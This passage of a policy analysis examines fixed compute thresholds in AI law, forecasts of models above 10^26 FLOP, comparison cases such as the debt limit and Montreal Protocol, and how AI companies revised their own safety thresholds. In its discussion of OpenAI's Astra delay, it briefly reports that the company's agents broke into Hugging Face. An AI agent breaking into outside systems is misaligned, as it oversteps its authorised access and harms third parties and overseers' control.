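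Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses the same definitions and adds a requirement for independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the one in Biden's order. That figure was meant to be temporary in the order, and when Illinois adopted it, the largest known training run was five times as large.

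The table compares each line with the largest run publicly known at the time. All the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Event | Largest known run | Line divided by that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 10^26 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| February 2024 | SB 1047 introduced, 10^26 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 2 |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act, 10^25 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
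| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, 10^26 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 2 |
| February 2025 | First known crossing of 10^26 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 signed, 10^26 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
| Early 2026 | RAISE Act amended, 10^26 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
| July 2026 | Illinois law, 10^26 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |

Only the American rules from 2023 to January 2025 resemble a high ceiling. The thresholds in the state laws that have already taken effect, or will in 2027, were never above the training compute of the largest models. These laws can therefore show how legislators treat a threshold that models have already passed, but not how developers behave as they approach one.

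### Crossed in a single jump

The record for the largest known training run passed 10^26 FLOP in a single jump. Google's Gemini Ultra reached about half of that threshold in December 2023, and no developer is known to have trained anything larger for the next 14 months. Grok-3 then raised the record ninefold, to 4.6 times the threshold.

In March 2024, CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* estimated that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every seven months. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, that rate gives a crossing of 10^26 FLOP in July 2024, seven months before Grok-3 crossed it. Yet Grok-3's size fit a growth trend well. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 gives 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. A trend can therefore be right about the size of training runs over two years and still miss the date when one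 passes a particular threshold.

Officials who waited to begin inspections until the largest training run so far was close to the ceiling might get no warning, because the next run could take the record from well below the ceiling to well above it. A duty to report planned training, like the one in Biden's order, would help, and an agreement on a ceiling could include one.

The first crossing may also have come earlier. Epoch AI labels its figure for Gemini Ultra "low-precision", and if the true total was twice as large, Google reached 10^26 in December 2023. For some models, Epoch AI has only benchmark scores to estimate from, and when it tested that method on models of known size, the average error was a factor of 2.2. Its figure for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, but it calls this speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that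 includes the threshold.

Nobody has published a full count of the models that have since crossed 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates put Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above the threshold. The total rises to eight with Claude Opus 4 and four models included on the basis of outsiders' guesses: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Fable 5.0 and Claude Mythos Preview. There may be others whose training compute no one has estimated. In July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number at "only a handful".

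The state laws do little to show how many models have passed 10^26 FLOP. California's transparency report must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but it need not give the training compute, so anyone who wants the number still has to estimate it.

Some of the best models have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including, according to Anthropic, most of its 2026 Claude models. SB 53 does not count these as frontier models, so California does not require transparency reports for them. The law was meant to keep up with the most advanced models, but within 15 months its definition excluded some of them.

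Better methods are the likely reason. CNAS estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency for language models was doubling every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when Biden signed his order would take about 5 × 10^24 now.

### Two forecasts of the crowd above the line

In the spring of 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. They expected the number to grow so fast that regulators would struggle to keep up.

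Epoch AI started with the compute of the largest run each year and assumed that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, would follow the distribution seen since 2010. In its central scenario, the number of notable models grows 18 per cent a year, and the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11 per cent. Epoch AI then sampled from this distribution and counted the models above each threshold. For 2030, it estimated 235 models above 10^26 FLOP, compared with 61 in a low scenario and 528 in a high one.

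Kumar and Manning began with all the computing used for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower weighted three times as heavily. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They allotted the largest model of each year between 5 and 50 per cent of the training total. They divided the total among size bands, giving most of it to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and added models to each band until its share ran out. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range.

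The last column of the table gives the number of models with public estimates above the threshold, followed by the total when speculative estimates and guesses are included. The figure for 2027 is the count in early December 2026.

| By the start of | Epoch AI, central scenario | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 7 (3–11) | 2, or 5 with guesses |
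| 2027 | 30 | 24 (12–38) | 3, or 8 with guesses |
| 2028 | 80 | 47 (27–81) | – |
| 2029 | – | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2030 | Over 200 | – | – |

Both forecasts look too high so far. For the start of 2026, Kumar and Manning's interval includes the higher count of five, but Epoch AI's central figure is ten. For 2027, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and Epoch AI's low scenario of about ten are both above five. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, so models without estimates could close some of the gap. But for the median forecast to be right, at least 16 such models would have to exceed the threshold.

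Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. This was a limited test because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included those years. The number of models already above 10^26 FLOP was also uncertain. They cited two in April 2025, but Epoch AI's list from a few months later gives a figure above 10^26 for only one model released by then.

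The most likely source of the error is the number of developers who followed xAI to that size. Epoch AI's tests showed that its early counts depended more on this number than on any other factor. Transformer reported that companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Stanford HAI also counted fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's central scenario had assumed growth.

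Another weak point may be that Kumar and Manning allocate 40 per cent of compute to training. Figures for OpenAI suggest that final training runs take only about 5 per cent of its compute. If developers have shifted compute from training to experiments and serving customers since 2023, a method fitted to earlier years will predict too many large models.

The forecasts did better at higher thresholds. Kumar and Manning expected between zero and five models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and the best public estimate puts GPT-6 Astra just below that threshold. For 10^28 FLOP, they expected three models by the end of 2028, with an interval from zero to eight. Epoch AI's central scenario puts the first such model in 2028, and its low scenario puts it in 2029 or later. A ceiling at 10^28 would therefore affect very few models when developers first reached it, and its inspectors would have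 much less work than a regulator who must handle every model above 10^26.

### Changing everything except the number

No American government that adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold is known to have raised it. When legislators wanted to lighten the burden on companies, they changed other parts of the law, as New York did when it cut its penalties and adopted the revenue test.

A revenue test takes away much of the pressure to raise a compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to train above 10^26 FLOP, but those with less than $500 million in revenue will have only the lighter duties. Kumar and Manning had similarly suggested that governments could make the duties more proportionate for less risky models while building their capacity to regulate. The research group LawAI also advises legislators to combine compute thresholds with exemptions and several tiers of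 requirements.

California also made its threshold harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology advises the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them and whether outsiders could check. It must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

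The California Department of Technology took comments on the definitions until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report in August.

SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If training runs keep growing, that favours a higher threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on California updating the definition. But the legislature also wrote that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. Better algorithms make that more likely,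 which is a reason to lower the threshold. The department will have to weigh the risk of covering too many harmless models against the risk of missing dangerous ones.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves automatically. In their example, a regulator would look at the largest existing model every three months and apply the rules to any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. They expected this to cover a nearly constant 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Applied to GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would set the threshold at 9 × 10^25. That is close to the number already in the state laws, which may help explain why no one has rushed to raise it. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, the moving threshold would pass 10^28 in 2029, 100 times a fixed threshold of 10^26.

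The federal government has since dropped compute from its main test. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, covers models based on a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before wider release. A capability test catches efficient models that a FLOP threshold would miss, but it can only be run on a finished model, so it could not replace a ban on training.

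The other adjustments would not suit a ban either. A ceiling that rose with the largest run would never stop runs from growing. An exemption for companies with low revenue would let a well-funded start-up train a model that everyone else was barred from training. Without these adjustments, companies seeking relief from a ceiling would have to challenge the number itself.

### The price of crossing

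Developers had little reason to fight over the 10^26 threshold because the consequences of crossing it were minor. Under SB 53, a developer can meet the transparency requirement with the system card it publishes alongside a new model. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted public safety frameworks voluntarily. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the roughly $500 million that Grok 4's final training run cost. The EU's duties are heavier, but a developer can still train a model of any size.

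No company is known to have cancelled or shrunk a training run because of these thresholds, so nobody had much to gain from changing them and legislators could leave them alone. The survival of 10^26 in three state laws is therefore weak evidence that a ban on training above a fixed compute limit would last.

The opposition these mild rules met is more informative. A governor vetoed one, a new president revoked another and withdrew a third, and New York weakened its law within months of passing it. These decisions had several causes, few of which concerned the 10^26 FLOP figure. A prohibition would restrict the same companies much more, so its supporters should expect at least as much resistance, probably starting before any training run reached the limit.

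## Comparison cases: do fixed limits hold once activity reaches them?

No developer has yet reached a compute limit that forbade it to go further, so nobody knows what governments would do at that point. In other fields, legislators and treaty members have set limits that required little change at first, and later had to decide whether to raise, keep or tighten them. The table compares three cases.

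| | US federal debt limit | EU Emissions Trading System, 2005–07 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the limit | Congress, by passing a law | National governments, subject to the European Commission's approval | Member states, by a two-thirds vote if they could not all agree |
| What happened if nobody acted | The limit stayed, and the government would in the end default | The permits expired after three years | The limit fell to half of 1986 levels |
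| Who gained from a higher limit | Everyone relying on spending or tax cuts that Congress had already approved | Companies that received free permits | Makers and users of the banned chemicals |

### The US debt limit

The debt limit is the most that the US government may owe. Congress sets it separately from the taxes and spending that determine how much the government borrows. As debt nears the limit, the Treasury can keep paying its bills for some months through accounting steps called extraordinary measures. After that it could not pay them all, and the U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* warns that a default would cause another financial crisis.

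Congress has always acted in time. The Treasury counts 78 occasions since 1960 on which Congress raised, extended or redefined the debt limit, 49 under Republican presidents and 29 under Democratic presidents. The limit rose from under $1 trillion in the early 1980s to over $12 trillion by the end of the 2000s, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Ceiling Q&A*. In July 2025 Congress raised it from $36.1 trillion to $41.1 trillion. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation calculated that the increase would last two years, and the Congressional Research Service expects borrowing to approach the new limit by September 2027.

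Since 2013 Congress has also suspended the debt limit eight times instead of setting a new figure. The limit resets when a suspension ends, and the Congressional Research Service finds that Congress has then waited to act until the Treasury had nearly run out of ways to pay.

The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress and the president may have agreed on the policies that increase the debt long before they debate the debt limit. By then, refusing to raise the limit means not paying for what they have already approved. A compute ceiling could face a similar problem if companies have already financed data centres. But the pressure to raise it should be weaker, because having to serve customers instead of training a larger model is much less severe than a national default.

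The debt limit has had some effect without stopping the growth of debt. Legislators have sometimes demanded budget rules in return for an increase.

### The first European carbon cap

In 2005 the European Union began to limit carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. A company must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits, and it can buy or sell permits. The total number of permits is the cap. The first three years were a trial, and each government proposed its own national cap for that period.

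Governments set the combined cap too high. The National Audit Office (2012), which audits public spending in the United Kingdom, puts the cap at 6,542 million tonnes over the three years and actual emissions at 6,093 million, about 7 per cent lower. Only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the UK emitted more than they had allocated.

The price of a permit fell from €30 to €10 in April and May 2006, according to the research institute Ifri, apparently after leaks showed that several countries had more spare permits than traders expected. By 2007 it was below 20 cents. Companies could not save these permits for the next period, so a surplus made them almost worthless. The low price showed that the cap was not binding. A compute ceiling would provide no such signal unless developers could trade the right to train.

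Companies had received most of their permits free, which gave them a reason to ask for more. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *The European Union’s Emissions Trading System in perspective* lists windfall profits among the trial's controversies, because electricity companies could charge customers for the market value of their free permits.

Those who wanted tighter caps benefited when the trial caps expired, because governments had to propose new ones for 2008 to 2012 and the Commission cut their proposals. Agence Europe's *2007 verified emissions from EU ETS businesses up slightly* reported hopes that this would end the over-allocation, but the financial crisis then kept permit prices low. A timeline by the think tank Agora Energiewende lists later fixes, including a single EU-wide cap from 2013, auctions in place of most free permits, a reserve that takes surplus permits off the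 market, and faster yearly cuts to the cap.

The trial is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a high compute ceiling, because it produced the measurements that the later caps needed. After only two years, ETC/ACC (2007), a European environmental data centre, could compare permits with emissions at 10,800 installations. But this record existed because companies had to report from the start, even though the cap did not bind, and a compute ceiling without inspections would not produce one.

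### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. It first froze each country's use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, so it was not a high ceiling, but it was much less strict than the complete ban that followed.

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol* already contained a later cut to 50 per cent of 1986 levels. This cut would apply unless two-thirds of the voting members, together responsible for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so opponents had to win a vote to stop it.

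Members could also tighten the limits. The *Montreal Protocol* requires them to base such changes on scientific assessments, circulate proposals six months ahead and seek consensus before voting. A decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament. It normally takes effect six months after members are notified, according to a note to the *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

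They used this power quickly. In June 1990, members meeting in London adopted the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out and came into force in March 1991. Members brought the phase-out forward at Copenhagen in 1992, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that those changes bound all members too. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a cap on HCFCs, which many companies used in place of CFCs. Part of that cap was a percentage of a country's earlier CFC use, and members cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8.

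Substitutes for CFCs made all this easier. Companies that could sell the substitutes gained from a ban, and users could keep their refrigerators. Better training methods are a partial substitute for very large runs, but a smaller model that matches a large one may be just as dangerous, whereas the CFC substitutes did less harm to the ozone layer.

### How AI companies have treated their own thresholds

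Anthropic and OpenAI have each written rules that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Models have now come close to several of these thresholds, although the thresholds do not limit training compute and no government enforces them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outruns the company's safety procedures. The policy defined levels of safeguards called ASLs. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it has kept those protections. That month it also narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated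 insiders working for a state, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

Anthropic removed another threshold as models approached it. The threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it issued a new version of the policy without that threshold or the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the remaining threshold for AI research, previously the next one up, is a model that can fit two years of AI progress into one.

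Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. An executive also said that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

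Williams and Freund accept much of this. They point out that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that it had reached a threshold. They also note that, since the policy's second version, a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor operated without them. They prefer an honest change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, though they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Some people had relied on the promise. In the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

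Anthropic has since reached the higher threshold as well. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that it told investors so on 10 November, basing this on what it expected from future models. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models were past the threshold. METR calculated that the company's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, against a threshold of 2. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

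At the threshold, the policy calls for more monitoring, security research and reporting, but does not require a halt. Anthropic slowed down later that month, but by a separate decision. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation with speed limits of this kind, and InfoQ reports that he suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

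OpenAI kept its threshold when a model reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

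OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers. The threshold was not the only cause of the delay, since OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), it also announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

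OpenAI's threshold delayed Astra by weeks but did not stop it. A compute ceiling would forbid the run altogether, which is closer to the open-ended pause that Anthropic gave up before ever having to carry it out.

### The commitment problem

A company or government that promises to stop later gives up little when it makes the promise and loses most when it reaches the limit. Suppose a company gains 3 immediately from accepting a ceiling, perhaps through public trust or lighter regulation, and will lose 10 when the ceiling starts to constrain it in four years. If it discounts future losses by 30 per cent a year, the loss counts as 10 × 0.7^4, or 2.4, so it accepts. Four years later the loss counts as the full 10. If the company would lose only 4 in fines and trust by breaking the promise, it will break it. A company that foresees this has even more reason to accept, because it expects to lose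 4 rather than 10.

A ceiling holds only if, once activity reaches it, those it limits would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Members of the Montreal Protocol found their limits cheaper to keep as substitutes improved. Congress is in the opposite position, since keeping the debt limit would be ruinous and raising it requires only a difficult vote.

AI developers will probably lose more by stopping as they buy more chips. A common ceiling would reduce one part of that loss, because their competitors would have to stop too. Anthropic dropped its promise partly because competitors had made no equivalent one. A common ceiling would weaken that excuse, but developers would still have it if they doubted that a rival country was complying.

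### Compute overhang

Under a fixed ceiling, companies can keep buying chips that they may not combine into a larger run. They could switch these chips to training soon after the ceiling was lifted or abandoned. If developers gave the largest run the same share of their chips and the same length of time as before, the possible jump would be

jump = (yearly growth in chips / yearly growth in the ceiling)^years

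| | After 1 year at the ceiling | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling, chips grow 2.5× a year | 2.5× | 16× | 98× |
| Fixed ceiling, chips grow 1.5× a year | 1.5× | 3.4× | 7.6× |
| Ceiling rises 1.58× a year, chips grow 2.5× | 1.6× | 3.9× | 9.8× |

Chip capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a 16-fold jump equals two and a half years of progress in training methods. Developers could make that jump in a single run of less than nine months, without any models of intermediate size from which to learn what to expect.

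The overhang does not make a ceiling worse than having none. Without a ceiling, training runs could have reached the same size gradually and earlier, leaving people less time to work on safety. The ceiling might also slow the growth in chips, because owners could no longer use them for the largest runs. But the overhang does make the commitment problem worse, because a country that left the agreement would gain more the longer it had waited.

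Governments could raise a ceiling in steps, but this would be slow. If they held it fixed for three years and then doubled it every six months, while chip capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the limit would take almost six more years to catch up with the hardware.

### Rules for changing a ceiling

Most proposals for AI ceilings say who may change the number, but few say what happens if nobody can agree. If the ceiling stays in force by default, those who want to keep it have an advantage, because raising it requires a decision. That advantage is not enough to hold the ceiling when the consequences of inaction are intolerable, as with the debt limit. Staying in force by default also keeps mistakes in place, including a ceiling set too high. An expiry date makes an agreement easier to sign and forces governments to reconsider the ceiling, as it did with the first European caps. But if talks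 fail, developers could use the whole overhang at once, and the United States exceeded the SALT II limits less than a year after the treaty was due to expire. Negotiators could get most of the benefit of an expiry date by setting a date for a new decision and keeping the old ceiling in force until they make one.

Requiring a large majority to raise the ceiling protects it from pressure by companies that have just built larger data centres. The Montreal Protocol made loosening harder than tightening. Cancelling its 50 per cent cut required the votes of members with two-thirds of consumption, while a further reduction originally required members with only half. Weighting votes by use gives the largest users great power. In the text that UNEP publishes, the London Amendment replaced the consumption test for adjustments with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. Votes weighted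 by compute would likewise give the United States a veto and China none, so China would probably insist on something like the London rule. In an agreement between those two countries alone, any change would need both to agree. However, if the bar is high, a government that cannot win a vote may leave the agreement instead.

Governments could also allow an increase only after developers had met certain conditions, such as working inspections or proven safeguards. Companies that want larger models would then have a reason to help develop those inspections and safeguards. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 works this way, although *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that it leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass. Anthropic often could not tell whether its models had crossed a line, which suggests that such a test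 is hard to write. Developers could argue that they had met vague conditions, while very strict ones would amount to a permanent ban. Conditions about verification would be easier to judge than conditions about safety, since inspectors either can or cannot re-run part of a training run.

Scheduled reductions worked well in the Montreal Protocol, where the cut would have happened without another vote. In a compute ceiling, they would partly offset better training methods. If a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP took effect in 2028 and halved every year, it would be 1.25 × 10^27 in 2031, still above GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. With efficiency improving threefold a year, the effective compute allowed would still grow 1.5-fold a year. A faster schedule could stop that growth, but nobody knows the rate of improvement well enough to choose one years ahead. Developers may also lack a substitute as good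 as the ones that replaced CFCs, and the commitment problem would recur at each reduction.

The last choice is when to review the compute ceiling. Congress usually waits to raise the debt limit until the Treasury is nearly out of options, when refusing an increase is most dangerous. An earlier review lets governments decide while less money depends on the decision. OpenAI has moved in this direction for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

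For a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP, governments could start a review when any developer plans a run above 10^27. If training compute grew fivefold a year, that would give them about 1.4 years before runs reached the ceiling. A margin much smaller than tenfold would be risky, since a single model, Grok-3, raised the record ninefold. Astra is already close to 10^27, so the review would be due almost immediately.

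An early review can also weaken a limit before the limit has stopped anyone. Anthropic rewrote its policy, in its words, "before we reach these higher levels", and removed the promise that would have burdened it most. Negotiators could guard against this by allowing an early review only to lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged, and by requiring the stricter vote for any increase.
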